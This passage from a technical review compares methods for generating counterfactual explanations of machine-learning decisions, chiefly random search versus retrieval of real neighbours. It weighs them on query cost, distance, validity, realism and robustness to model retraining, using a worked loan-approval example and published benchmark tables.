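Other recent papers report seconds instead of queries. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) is one of them, but it reports preparation and explanation times separately. Its method needs more than black-box access because it reads the internal structure of a random forest. It divides the space of possible records into boxes with constant predictions and stores them in a type of KD-tree. Its running time still follows the same pattern as retrieval. On breast cancer data, preparation took 557 seconds, and the next 1,000 explanations took 45 seconds in total. DiCE needed no preparation but took 1,951 seconds for 1,000 explanations. At these average rates, *Counterfactual Maps* becomes faster overall at the 293rd explanation. On the COMPAS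 data, where preparation took 0.2 seconds, it was faster from the first explanation.

Running time doesn't show how many queries a method makes, because it includes all the other computation. When Gu and colleagues raised the number of trial edits from 5 to 80, the running time less than tripled, from 26 to 74 seconds, so much of that time evidently went on work that doesn't grow with the number of trials. A reader therefore couldn't work out from the timings what the method would cost through a paid interface.

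### Batches, limits and yes-or-no answers

Many models can score 1,000 records in one call almost as quickly as a single record. Random perturbation benefits most from this, because its draws don't depend on one another. Retrieval can also submit the whole table in batches. NICE can submit each round as one batch, so 210 queries take at most 20 calls.

ACE benefits less from batching because it needs each answer before choosing the next query. If an interface accepted 1,000 records per call and always responded in 0.2 seconds, the 28,000 queries of Growing Spheres would take 29 calls and about six seconds. ACE could submit its first 30 points together but would then need 41 separate calls, taking more than eight seconds in total, excluding its own calculations. If the interface charged a penny per record, Growing Spheres would cost about £280 and ACE 71p. If it charged a fixed price per call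 instead, Growing Spheres would be cheaper.

Saving earlier predictions helps under either arrangement. In Gu and colleagues' method, each candidate changes only a few people in the group, so the explainer can reuse the predictions for everyone else. A candidate that changes three people in a group of 50 needs three queries instead of 50.

Under a rate limit, the timing of queries matters as well as their number. If the limit is ten queries a second, labelling 10,000 records takes about 17 minutes, but the lender can do it overnight. A random search of 300 queries takes 30 seconds while the applicant waits. Brughmans and colleagues mention Belgian customs, which processes about 9.5 declarations a second and might want explanations for the suspicious ones. If the model flagged one declaration in a hundred, NICE would need about 5.4 queries a second at 57 queries per explanation, which is within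 the limit. Random search would need 28.5 queries a second at 300 per explanation, so its backlog would keep growing.

If the interface returns only yes or no, random draws and retrieval take the same amount of work, but most of NICE's queries are wasted because NICE uses them to compare scores. The explainer can instead start from the approved neighbour and restore the applicant's values one at a time, keeping each restored value only if the model still approves. One pass takes d queries, or 20 where NICE might take 210. Starting from neighbour A in the loan example, this method restores the debt, keeps the other two changes and reaches the same counterfactual as NICE with three queries instead of five.

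## Measured validity, proximity and speed

On the loan rule, twenty random draws of the applicant's income get about as close as a search through 1,000 evenly spread records. The loan rule is a weak guide to which method does better in practice, because real models have more features and more irregular boundaries, and real applicants cluster. In the most direct test, Kavouras and colleagues ran two random generators and two neighbour-based generators on the same data and models. The random generators usually found counterfactuals that required smaller changes, often by a wide margin. However, the test was about groups of people, and its averages exclude anyone whose prediction didn't flip.

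### Four generators inside GLANCE

GLANCE looks for the few actions that would get most refused people approved. Finding the best small set is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always succeeds, so GLANCE chooses from the candidates that a generator supplies. The main algorithm, C-GLANCE, has four steps:

1. Sort the affected people into many small clusters and find the centre of each.
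2. Generate several counterfactuals for each centre and record the changes as actions.
3. Merge the two most similar clusters, counting both how alike the people are and how alike their actions are. Repeat until only four (or eight) clusters remain.
4. From each remaining cluster's candidates, keep the action that flips the most people in it.

Each person then takes the chosen action that works for them and requires the least change. The other algorithm, T-GLANCE, divides people with a decision tree and gives everyone in a branch the same action.

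With candidates from DiCE's random option, C-GLANCE and T-GLANCE both did well against five rival methods. When limited to four actions, C-GLANCE beat a rival on cost or effectiveness without doing worse on the other in 39 of 72 comparisons, and a rival beat C-GLANCE in the same way in one. For T-GLANCE, the figures were 30 and two.

Kavouras and colleagues then swapped the generators on five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Default Credit (30,000 credit-card customers) and HELOC (9,871 homeowners applying for credit against their homes). On each they trained a neural network, a logistic regression (which adds up weighted features, much as the loan rule does) and XGBoost (which adds up the outputs of many decision trees). They tested each model with two algorithms and two limits on the number of actions, for a total of 60 cases. Random Sampling, which changes only the three most important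 features, had the lowest cost in 41 cases, DiCE's random option in 15, neighbours moved back towards the centre in three, and unaltered neighbours in one.

That count gives a narrow win the same weight as a fifteenfold difference, and it leaves out how many people each set of actions reached. The table shows selected results for C-GLANCE with four actions. Each cell gives the average cost, with effectiveness in brackets.

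| Data and model | Random Sampling | DiCE random | Scaled neighbours | Plain neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 1.40 (100%) | 1.55 (100%) | 20.95 (99.9%) | 21.52 (99.9%) |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 9.60 (82.8%) | 19.99 (98.9%) | 20.92 (99.7%) | 19.30 (99.5%) |
| Default Credit, XGBoost | 2.25 (91.5%) | 3.68 (98.1%) | 3.09 (100%) | 3.80 (100%) |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 1.31 (100%) | 1.21 (100%) | 2.02 (100%) | 4.21 (100%) |
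| COMPAS, neural network | 2.08 (100%) | 2.34 (100%) | 1.74 (100%) | 2.27 (100%) |

The cost rule comes from earlier work by Ley and colleagues. Costs of exactly 1.0, with no variation between data splits, appear repeatedly, which suggests that changing one category costs one unit. Kavouras and colleagues attribute the high costs on HELOC to its having only numerical features.

The first row is the strongest evidence for random changes. The neighbours' cost is 15 times as high, and the difference can't come from who is left out, because both kinds of generator reach practically everyone. The neighbours' cost is probably higher because a neighbour differs from the cluster centre in nearly all 23 features, and the cost includes every difference. Changing one or two influential features is usually enough to push a logistic regression over its threshold. Across the 15 combinations of data and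 model for C-GLANCE with four actions, the median cost of Random Sampling was about a third of the cost of plain neighbours.

GLANCE's costs depend on its generator, so Kavouras and colleagues are wrong to conclude that they stay low in almost all cases whichever generator it uses. On HELOC with logistic regression, the highest cost among the five rival methods was 3.57. C-GLANCE's cost is well below that with random candidates and six times as high with plain neighbours. A good part of GLANCE's advantage on this dataset seems to come from the generator.

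### The people left out of the average

The HELOC result for XGBoost is much harder to interpret. Random Sampling's counterfactuals are, on average, half as far away as those from plain neighbours, but it finds no valid counterfactual for about one in six affected people. The average leaves out these people, who are probably the ones furthest from approval.

If Random Sampling had to reach as many people as plain neighbours did, a rough calculation shows that its average cost would rise to 19.3 only if the additional people had an average cost of about 67, seven times that of the people it did reach. The last few people may have costs that high. In a separate experiment on the same data and model, Kavouras and colleagues deliberately let C-GLANCE reach fewer people. The average cost was 8.45 when it reached 82.5% of people and 11.53 when it reached 90.7%. If the cost for the first group stayed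 the same, the additional people had an average cost of about 42. The published averages therefore don't show which generator would have had the lower cost for the same people.

Random Sampling changes at most three features, which probably explains both why its changes are small and why it sometimes fails. In a model built from decision trees, raising a feature past the highest value at which any tree splits on it has no further effect, so changing three features may not be enough, however large the changes. DiCE's random option, which can change every feature, found counterfactuals for 98.9% of people, with changes about as large as those required by the neighbours.

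Random Sampling proposed smaller feature changes than plain neighbours in 58 of the 60 cases. In 25 of those, it also reached at least as many people. In nine, it reached over five percentage points fewer; all nine were on HELOC or Default Credit, and eight involved XGBoost. Two of its 41 wins, both on HELOC, fall just below the 80% effectiveness that Kavouras and colleagues require of a practical solution.

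Scaled neighbours also beat DiCE's random option on both cost and effectiveness on Default Credit with XGBoost and on Adult. The count includes neither result because Random Sampling had an even lower cost.

The four cases where neighbours beat Random Sampling all came from COMPAS with C-GLANCE. COMPAS has about 6,000 records and six features, the fewest of the five datasets, so it's the dataset most likely to contain a close match. In two of the four cases, the margin was smaller than the standard deviation between data splits. The clearest win was for scaled neighbours with the neural network and eight actions, which scored 1.08 against 1.74 for Random Sampling.

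The 60 cases are not all independent tests. For T-GLANCE with logistic regression and XGBoost, the neighbour results on every dataset except German Credit are identical for four and eight actions, including the standard deviations. Perhaps the tree stopped growing early, so raising the limit made no difference.

### From groups back to one applicant

These results don't directly answer the question for an individual. In GLANCE, a retrieved neighbour is certain to be valid for the cluster centre but not for the cluster's members, which is why plain neighbours worked for only 93.5% of people in one HELOC case.

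The rule for choosing actions also matters. Suppose a cluster contains three refused applicants who score 5, 11 and 17 under the loan rule, and its centre is the applicant from earlier, who scores 11. Moving from the centre to neighbours A, B and C adds 12.8, 18.5 and 13 points. Applied to the whole cluster, the changes for A or C get two applicants approved, and those for B get all three approved. C-GLANCE would therefore keep the changes for B, even though B is the most distant neighbour, at 0.5625, and A, at 0.34, would be better for the central applicant alone.

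Suppose a random search proposes a raise of 30 thousand. This adds 15 points and gets all three approved at a distance of 0.375. The raise is larger than the applicant needs, since 18 thousand would be enough, but no action that works for the whole group has a smaller distance. Overshooting is therefore a fault in an individual counterfactual but can help a group action by getting the harder cases approved.

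The same rule may explain why moving neighbours back towards the centre had uneven results. It roughly halved the size of the actions on German Credit, but on HELOC it made little difference and sometimes increased their size. An action that only just gets a centre approved will fail for many people around it, so the selection step tends to pick the larger actions that came from harder clusters.

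The group setting seems to disadvantage neighbours in particular. Going from four actions to eight in C-GLANCE lowered the cost of plain neighbours in all 15 combinations of data and model, but lowered that of Random Sampling in only ten. On German Credit, the cost of plain neighbours about doubled under T-GLANCE, where people cannot choose between actions, while that of Random Sampling rose by around a tenth or less. Individual explanations give each person a separate action, so neighbours should do better there than in GLANCE. They may still not catch up with Random Sampling, since on HELOC with logistic regression and eight actions their cost was 17.3, against 1.19 for Random Sampling.

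Using more actions can also raise the average cost. For the neural network on HELOC, Random Sampling's average cost rose from 2.53 with four actions to 10.01 with eight, while the share of people it reached rose from 94.0% to 98.6%. C-GLANCE prioritized effectiveness, and reaching the additional people raised the average.

GLANCE offers no evidence on which generator is fastest. Kavouras and colleagues say they wrote Random Sampling to run more efficiently than DiCE, but they publish running times only for the DiCE-based runs. In those runs, C-GLANCE took between about one and five and a half minutes for a whole population.

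### What-If, NICE and MOC on individual records

Dandl and colleagues compared the three methods in their R package on individual records. What-If retrieves neighbours, NICE copies a neighbour's values one at a time, and MOC is the evolutionary search. They trained five models on each of six datasets and explained ten records per dataset with each model, giving 300 explanations per method. Some of the records describe people, as in the German Credit and diabetes data, but others are tic-tac-toe boards or sensor readings.

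What-If was the fastest method and slowed down least as the data grew, but its counterfactuals were the furthest away and changed the most features. MOC's counterfactuals were the closest and changed the fewest features, with NICE in between. One would expect this ordering from the loan example, where the nearest real person is at a distance of 0.34 and copying only the useful values reduces the distance to 0.30.

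MOC's success supports random perturbation only indirectly, because the study has no plain random search and MOC uses each generation of candidates to determine which changes to keep. But MOC does start from random values. With the default settings that Dandl and colleagues used, it draws these from each feature's observed range and then resets many of them to the person's own. It is less likely to reset a feature that strongly influences the prediction for that person. This individual measure of influence is a better guide than permutation importance when a feature, such as the unpaid court judgment, is decisive for a few people and irrelevant to most.

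The comparison also somewhat favours MOC, because Dandl and colleagues scored the counterfactuals on distance, number of changes and closeness to real data, three measures that MOC optimises directly. They also combined these measures into a single figure, the hypervolume, which is larger when a set of counterfactuals offers better trade-offs. MOC had the highest hypervolume, closely followed by NICE. MOC's high score is unsurprising because it runs until its own hypervolume stops improving.

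Each method returned a set of counterfactuals, which probably makes the neighbour-based methods look worse than if they had returned only one. What-If supplied ten neighbours per record. Dandl and colleagues removed any that another neighbour dominated, but this still leaves some distant ones. In the loan example, A and C would both remain, with an average distance of about 0.41, although the applicant could look at A alone.

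Dandl and colleagues ran NICE with the option to continue until it reaches the neighbour, and pooled the valid records from all three of its reward functions. The later records are further from the person but may be closer to real data, so many of them would pass the filter. A lender running NICE in the ordinary way would get closer counterfactuals than this comparison suggests.

The same choice affects the running times. On a dataset with 100 features, NICE took about twice as long as MOC. Rebuilding a neighbour that differs in every feature requires 5,050 candidates, or 15,150 for three reward functions. MOC, with 20 candidates per generation and at most 500 generations, would create about 10,000. Ordinary NICE would stop long before 5,050 if a few copied values were enough. On datasets with few records, NICE was faster than MOC even in this extended form.

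What-If is fast only if each prediction takes little time. The largest dataset has 88,588 records, and What-If has to query the model about once per record to find those with the desired prediction. NICE also has to label records before picking a neighbour, and then queries the model on its own candidates. If a company charged for each prediction, a single explanation on that dataset would cost far more with What-If or NICE than with MOC.

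Most of the published results are ranks, with all the methods' counterfactuals for a record sorted from best to worst. Ranks can be combined across very different datasets, but they don't show whether What-If's counterfactuals were slightly further away or several times as far.

### How far from the optimum

Khouna and colleagues' method calculates the closest possible counterfactual exactly, so they could measure how much further away other methods' counterfactuals were. They divided the average distance of each method's counterfactuals by the optimal average distance, so a ratio of 1 is perfect. They tested each method on 1,000 records per random forest, and each forest had 100 trees.

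One of the other methods was DiCE, which Khouna and colleagues describe as gradient-free and based on sampling. They don't name the DiCE option they used. The description fits the random option best, though the genetic search also needs no gradients.

Another was LIRE, which isn't a black-box method but is a useful stand-in for retrieval. A forest divides the possible records into boxes, and LIRE considers only the boxes that contain at least one training record. It then moves the person to the nearest edge of the closest suitable box. Every unaffected person in the training data is inside one of the suitable boxes, so none of them can be closer than the nearest such box. If LIRE finds that box, as it is designed to, plain retrieval from the same records can't achieve a lower ratio.

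| Data | Features | DiCE ratio | DiCE failures | LIRE ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | categories, yes/no | 1.0 | 15.1% | 1.1 |
| FICO credit | categories, yes/no | 1.3 | 16.6% | 1.3 |
| Breast cancer | scores from 1 to 10 | 2.8 | 2.2% | 2.3 |
| Diabetes | numerical | 4.4 | 1.0% | 2.4 |
| Seeds | numerical | 4.8 | 1.0% | 3.4 |

LIRE never failed, for the same reason that retrieval never does.

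When the features are categories or yes/no answers, DiCE gets close to the optimum but returns nothing for about one record in six. When they are scores or numbers, it nearly always finds a counterfactual, but one about three to five times as far from the record as necessary. This makes sense for a search that draws values at random, because a yes/no feature has only one other value and the search can't overshoot, whereas a numerical feature usually has a wide range of values that work, most of them much further away than necessary. On the loan rule, the average valid single change from DiCE's random option is about 2.5 times the optimal distance, close to the breast cancer figure.

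Like the HELOC averages, the ratios near 1 may be misleading because they cover only the valid counterfactuals. The records without one may well be the difficult ones.

The comparison with LIRE doesn't show that retrieval finds closer counterfactuals than random search on numerical data, because plain retrieval could be further away than LIRE by an unknown amount. However, LIRE's boxes shrink as a forest grows, which makes it more like plain retrieval. On the diabetes data, LIRE's ratio rose from 1.7 with five trees to 2.4 with 100, while DiCE's fell from 5.8 to 4.4, so DiCE was still much further away. This at least suggests that the gap in GLANCE would be smaller, and might even reverse, if the random search weren't restricted to three features and had no selection step to discard its worst candidates.

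Both methods changed one breast tissue sample more than necessary. The forest classified it as benign, and raising a single score from 4 to 5 was enough to change that to malignant. DiCE raised that score to 7 and a second one from 4 to 5, for a total change of 4. Undoing needless changes, as described for random perturbation, would probably have taken DiCE's result back to the optimum, since it already included the necessary increase. LIRE changed four scores by a total of 6, including the necessary one. The other three changes came from staying close to real records.

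DiCE was far slower than LIRE, taking 0.9 to 2 seconds per explanation. LIRE took 0.5 to 24 milliseconds, after 2 to 33 seconds of preparation. Retrieval should share much of LIRE's speed advantage because it also does most of its computation in advance and then searches a list for the nearest item. DiCE's times include its software overhead, so a random search with less overhead would narrow the gap.

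### Broader benchmarks

The larger benchmarks cover more methods but provide less evidence about these two approaches. *CEL* compares 14 methods on 18 datasets, using the same data splits and models for all. DiCE changed the fewest features of any method for individual explanations. SACE, which *CEL* attributes to Keane and Smyth's work on reusing good pairs, produced much more distant counterfactuals than the rest.

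It's unclear whether this is another win for random changes over real cases. *CEL* lists DiCE among the methods that solve an optimisation problem, so this may be the original framework rather than the random option. SACE isn't plain retrieval, and if it kept Keane and Smyth's limit of two changed features, it would probably be among the sparsest methods. It wasn't in the top three, which suggests that the implementation differs from the original. *CEL* has no plain nearest-neighbour method that could settle the question.

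Guidotti judged the use of real data more favourably in an earlier benchmark, which covers validity, number of changes, stability, running time and other properties. Explainers that return records from a dataset, or that build counterfactuals only from real feature values, typically gave the best trade-offs, though they didn't stand out on any single property. Methods that generate artificial records by optimisation were easy to tune for some properties but often failed to account for others, and they were typically inefficient. Guidotti presents the benchmark as a showcase rather than a ranking.

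This doesn't contradict the results from GLANCE or the R package. A method can be second or third on every measure and still offer the best compromise, which a comparison of distance alone won't show. For a different perspective, Guidotti recommends a 2021 benchmark by de Oliveira and Martens that focuses more on proximity. That benchmark, like most early comparisons, evaluated each method on a single counterfactual per person.

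The studies are too different for their figures to be pooled. They measure distance in different ways, and none compares random search with nearest-neighbour search on the same individuals using the same number of queries.

| Study | Methods closest to the two | Data and models | Measure of distance | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kavouras and colleagues | Two random and two neighbour-based generators | Five datasets about people, three models | Cost of actions, for people who flip | Four or eight actions per population; queries not reported | Random changes cheapest in 56 of 60 cases, sometimes reaching fewer people |
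| Dandl and colleagues | What-If, NICE, MOC | Six mixed datasets, five models, ten records each | Gower distance, mostly as ranks | Ten neighbours; up to 15,150 candidates for NICE and about 10,000 for MOC | What-If fastest and furthest, MOC closest |
| Khouna and colleagues | DiCE (option not named), LIRE | Five datasets, random forests | Ratio to the exact optimum, for valid results | 1,000 explanations per forest; time measured, not queries | DiCE near the optimum on categories but with more failures, 2.8 to 4.8 times as far on scores and numbers |
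| *CEL* | DiCE (option not named), SACE | 18 datasets, two models per task | Euclidean distance, combined with mismatches for categories | Time measured, not queries | DiCE changed the fewest features, SACE was much more distant |
| Guidotti | Explainers that use real records or values | Several datasets and classifiers | One of many properties | Time measured | Real records and values gave the best trade-offs |

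## Realism and stability: what a more distant counterfactual can offer

The nearest real person, such as neighbour A in the loan example, is usually further away than the closest counterfactual a search could find. But somebody actually has A's combination of values, and A's score of 23.8 is well above the 20 that the lender requires, while a raise to 48 thousand only just meets that requirement. The extra distance may be worth accepting if it makes the explanation more believable or keeps it true for longer.

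### Counterfactuals with no real case behind them

A model makes predictions even for records unlike anything in its training data, so it can approve records in small regions that contain no real people. If a search for the closest counterfactual ends in such a region, the explanation reflects an accident of how the model was fitted. Laugel and colleagues give the example of a physician who receives an explanation that no existing medical case supports, which they call useless and possibly dangerous.

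Their 2019 paper proposes a condition to rule this out. A counterfactual e is "justified" if a continuous path leads from it to a training record a that the model classifies correctly, and the prediction stays the same along the whole path:

f(h(t)) = f(e) for every t from 0 to 1, with h(0) = a and h(1) = e.

An explainer with black-box access can't query every point on a path, so Laugel and colleagues accept a chain of points instead. Each point is less than a small distance ε from the next, and all have the same prediction.

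A retrieved person whom the model classified correctly automatically satisfies the condition, because that person is the real case the path must reach. If the model approved someone who went on to default, that person needs a path to another record that the model classified correctly. Edited neighbours have no such guarantee, even though NICE starts from a correctly classified neighbour, because it may copy only some of that neighbour's values, and a region of refusals could then separate the result from every real case.

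To measure the risk for one person, Laugel and colleagues use the following test:

1. Find the nearest record that the model correctly puts in the other class. Draw many points evenly from a ball around the person that reaches just as far as this record.
2. Query the model and keep the points that it puts in the other class. Link any two that are less than ε apart.
3. Count the points with a chain of links to the record as justified.
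4. Widen the search, shell by shell, to the next nearest correctly classified records, and see whether the remaining groups connect to any of them. Groups that stop growing without reaching a record are unjustified.

The test used a random forest of 200 trees on four datasets. The worst results came from data on reoffending, where 81% of the people tested had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. On average, 27% of the counterfactuals in a person's neighbourhood were unjustified. On the Boston house-price data, switching from the random forest to a support vector machine, which draws smoother boundaries, lowered the share of records at risk from 63% to 29%.

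The 81% is how often a pocket exists somewhere in the neighbourhood, not how often a search returns an unjustified counterfactual. Laugel and colleagues also ran three search methods on the records with the highest risk, where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the reoffending data, 94% of the counterfactuals from Growing Spheres, a random search, were justified. The lowest share for any method was 63%, on a small dataset of iris flowers.

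HCLS, a method that looks for confident predictions within a fixed distance, did at least as well as Growing Spheres on every dataset, but the gain was at most two percentage points except on one artificial dataset. Laugel and colleagues suggest that HCLS's counterfactuals may lie further from the person and so avoid the pockets.

Checking that a counterfactual is justified can reveal artefacts of the model, but not impossible combinations of values. The lender's rule is linear, so all the records it approves form one connected region and every counterfactual is justified, including a 24-year-old with 14 years of employment. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression never produces unjustified counterfactuals, for the same reason.

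### A path through dense data

*FACE* (2019), short for "Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations", sets a stricter requirement. The counterfactual has to be in a region with plenty of real data, and so does the route to it. The method measures a straight step γ between two records as

d = ∫ −log p(γ(t)) ‖γ′(t)‖ dt,

where p is the estimated density of the data. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), which extends the method, explains the formula as adding up small segments of the step, each weighted by how unlikely the data there are. A step through empty space therefore counts as longer than an equally long step through a crowd. (The density has to be scaled to stay below 1, or the weights become negative.)

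Suppose the straight line from the loan applicant to A crosses a gap where the density is 0.01. The weight is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6, so the step of 0.34 has a weighted length of 1.57. B is further away, but a series of short steps from one real person to the next leads there. These steps total 0.6 and pass through a density of about 0.2. The weight is 1.6, so this route has a weighted length of 0.97, and *FACE* would return B.

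*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) describes a search that connects each training record to its nearest neighbours, removes connections the user has ruled out, and runs Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes in a network. The search always returns a stored record that meets the user's requirements, so it is still a form of retrieval, but it uses route length to decide which record is nearest.

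The widely used implementation in the CARLA library stores a table of connections between all pairs of records, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of records. At eight bytes per entry, 10,000 records need 800 megabytes and 100,000 need 80 gigabytes. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* therefore searches only a sample of the data, which loses some of the close neighbours that make the method attractive. Storing only each record's few actual connections would avoid most of this memory use.

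### People the applicant can't become

A real record shows that someone has a certain combination of values, but not that the applicant can acquire them. Suppose the applicant is 45 and has missed a payment, while A is 38 and has never missed one. A is realistic, but the applicant can't become seven years younger or undo the missed payment.

Rules can exclude some of these cases. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* specifies for each feature whether it may rise, fall or change at all. For example, age may only rise, and a loan applicant can't be told to change the value of a currency. Retrieval can apply such rules to the whole record, and *FACE* can apply them to every connection.

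Neither rules nor a dense path solves the problem of life history. Each step on the path is a different person, recorded at a single moment. People with two, three, four and five years of employment may all be on file because they started work in different years, and some may have had advantages that the table doesn't record. The lender would need to follow the same customers over time to find out whether people move along the path.

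In credit data, a more realistic counterfactual can be less useful to the applicant. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, looked at three features that count a borrower's late payments. Nearly all the people whom the model correctly approved had paid on time. A method that keeps counterfactuals close to real data proposed similarly clean records, while a method that minimises change often left the late payments alone. Pawelczyk and colleagues find the unchanged late payments counterintuitive, and they are indeed unusual for an approved borrower. But the counts describe the past, so an applicant can only wait for them to fall. Someone who needs a loan soon may be better served by a counterfactual that leaves them unchanged.

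Rarity is also a poor test of whether a counterfactual is acceptable. Tan and colleagues warn that some meaningful cases are rare and that historical data may contain few people from some groups. If a lender has seldom approved single parents, its data would contain no dense path to approval for a single parent, whatever its current model would decide.

### When the lender retrains

An applicant may need a year to get a raise, and the lender may update its model in the meantime. If the new model gives income a weight of 0.48 instead of 0.5, an applicant with an income of 48 scores 23.04 + 4 − 8 = 19.04, and the lender refuses again. A's record scores 20.16 + 10 − 7.2 = 22.96 and is still approved. The same margin protects an applicant who doesn't quite reach the target. Under the original rule, an income of 47 is too low for someone relying on the raise alone, but someone who matches A's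 years of employment and debt could earn 7 thousand less than A and still get the loan.

Pawelczyk and colleagues studied this for equally good models. Many models can fit the same data about equally well and still disagree about individuals, and a lender may have little reason to prefer one of them. They compare the cheapest counterfactual of any kind, at cost c_S, with the cheapest one that the data distribution supports, at cost c_D. Under one fixed model,

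c_D ≥ c_S,

because adding a requirement can't make the minimum smaller. They also derive an upper limit, c_D ≤ 2c_S, for an idealised generator that reproduces the data distribution perfectly. The limit doesn't apply to retrieval from a finite file. B is 2.5 times as far from the loan applicant as the closest counterfactual, and with an unlucky file the nearest neighbour could be further still.

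The claim that data-supported counterfactuals last longer rests on experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues on two credit datasets, HELOC and Give Me Some Credit. They produced counterfactuals for one model and then checked them on others whose error rates were within about five percentage points, including models of a different type. They compared two methods that search for small changes, Growing Spheres and an exact method for linear models, with a data-supported method that used a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate realistic records.

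The autoencoder's counterfactuals remained valid more often in every comparison except the one on HELOC where the original model was a random forest and the new one was linear. They also required larger changes on both datasets, measured by either the sum of the changes or the largest single change. But when the original HELOC model was linear and the new one was a random forest, only about 4% to 14% of counterfactuals remained valid, whichever method had produced them.

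None of these methods retrieves a neighbour, so the study supports retrieval only by analogy. A recent benchmark, *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026), tests retrieval directly. Kostrzewa and Zięba trained five neural networks on each of four numerical datasets and made 200 altered versions of every network. The alterations were new random starting weights, resampled training data, a different architecture, a few wrong labels and slight changes to the weights. The explainer never saw the altered versions.

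When the model was altered, the nearest unaffected record remained valid in 82% to 95% of cases, depending on the dataset. Counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' gradient method, which represents the search for the smallest change here, remained valid in only 52% to 68%. Even the most disruptive alteration, resampling the training data, changed fewer than 5% of predictions on the test data. The closest counterfactuals fail this often because they all lie next to the decision boundary, where the predictions that change are likely to be.

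On breast cancer data, the neighbours were 1.3 times as far away as the gradient method's results, and on the other three datasets they were 2.0 to 2.7 times as far. The extra distance looks reasonable for a lender whose advice takes months to follow, because on HELOC the gradient method's advice still worked only slightly more than half the time after the model changed.

### Dense data can be near the boundary

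Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024) report results that don't fit this pattern in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*. They compared FACE with Growing Spheres and DiCE on neural networks, again changing the architecture, the training sample or the random starting weights. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that stayed valid after retraining on a resampled dataset, and the average distance from each counterfactual to its nearest training records.

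| Method | Diabetes, still valid | Diabetes, distance to data | HELOC, still valid | HELOC, distance to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FACE* | 69% | 0.25 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Growing Spheres | 85% | 0.36 | 79% | 0.77 |
| DiCE | 89% | 0.50 | 78% | 1.00 |

*FACE* produced the most realistic counterfactuals, but they were the least durable. It also ranked last for durability under the other two kinds of model change on both datasets. On the diabetes data, its counterfactuals were slightly further from the person than those of Growing Spheres, so neither realism nor distance made them durable.

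A likely explanation is that the density formula uses the density of all the data, including people the model refuses. In both datasets the two classes overlap heavily, and Kostrzewa and Zięba's networks classified only about 73% of cases correctly. Much of the dense data is therefore close to the boundary, and the shortest path through it ends at the first approved person on the other side. Tan and colleagues make the same point about density in general, and instead measure how typical a record is of the desired class.

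With that measure, density seems to help. Tan and colleagues checked each counterfactual on seven types of model. On the Adult census data, an average of 90% of the models accepted a counterfactual, and this fell to 82% without the method's density term. The average fell from 73% to 64% on COMPAS and from 76% to 72% on HELOC. The seven models also disagreed more about records in sparse regions, clearly on Adult and less regularly on HELOC.

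A real approved person is thus a better choice than a point on the boundary, but only because such people tend to be some way inside the favourable region. Being real isn't enough, because the nearest approved person may have only just been approved.

### Keeping only the neighbours with a margin

*Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) proposes "robust nearest-neighbour counterfactual explanations" (RNCE), a method that checks whether a counterfactual has enough margin to stay valid if the neural network's weights change. For each training record, it calculates the worst prediction that could result if every weight could move up or down by a fixed amount. It then returns the nearest record that would still be approved in that worst case. An optional line search moves from that record back towards the person, applying the same check at each point.

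If each of the three weights in the loan rule can move by 0.05, the worst case is 0.45 × income + 1.95 × years − 0.45 × debt. A then scores 20.55 and passes. C originally scored slightly higher than A, but falls from 24 to 19.65 and fails because C's larger income and debt magnify the change in the weights. The raise in income to 48 also fails, with a score of 16.5.

An artificial record can pass the same check, so once the required margin is set, the explainer doesn't need a real person's record to meet it. If only the applicant's years of employment changed, to eight, the worst-case score would be 20.1 at a distance of 0.30. This record is closer than A and changes one feature instead of three.

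The benchmark by Kostrzewa and Zięba includes several methods designed to leave a margin. Each cell gives the share of counterfactuals that stayed valid, averaged over all the model changes. The number in brackets is the distance from the person.

| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (Wachter) | 67.8% (1.16) | 58.6% (0.45) | 60.2% (0.31) | 52.1% (0.44) |
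| Nearest neighbour | 94.8% (1.55) | 85.9% (1.20) | 82.0% (0.72) | 83.1% (0.86) |
| RNCE | 98.5% (1.57) | 97.9% (1.34) | 98.9% (0.86) | 99.2% (0.95) |
| RobX | 99.9% (1.92) | 100.0% (1.36) | 99.9% (0.80) | 100.0% (0.96) |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% (1.86) | 99.3% (1.13) | 97.1% (0.53) | 97.8% (0.92) |
| APΔS | 58.5% (0.69) | 83.5% (0.28) | 95.7% (0.24) | 94.7% (0.36) |

Filtering the neighbours adds little distance. RNCE's counterfactuals were between 1% and 19% further away than the plain neighbours, and the failure rate fell from between 5% and 18% to about 2% or less. RNCE's formal guarantee covers only small changes to the weights, so its good results after full retraining may not hold beyond the networks tested. RNCE also needs access to the model's weights, so an explainer with only black-box access cannot use it.

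*Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022) introduced RobX for models whose parameters give little idea of how much retraining will change them. RobX needs only the model's scores. It makes many small random changes to a candidate, queries the model on each, and subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their mean. A low result means the candidate is near a boundary or in a small pocket, so RobX moves it towards an approved training record that passes the same check. Kostrzewa and Zięba used 1,000 random changes per check, so checking ten candidates would take as many queries as labelling 10,000 people.

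An easier option is to require the neighbour to have a higher score, say 23 instead of 20 under the loan rule. The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, describes several similar methods. It also reports a finding that a high score may not be enough for complicated models, which is why methods such as RobX also check the surrounding points.

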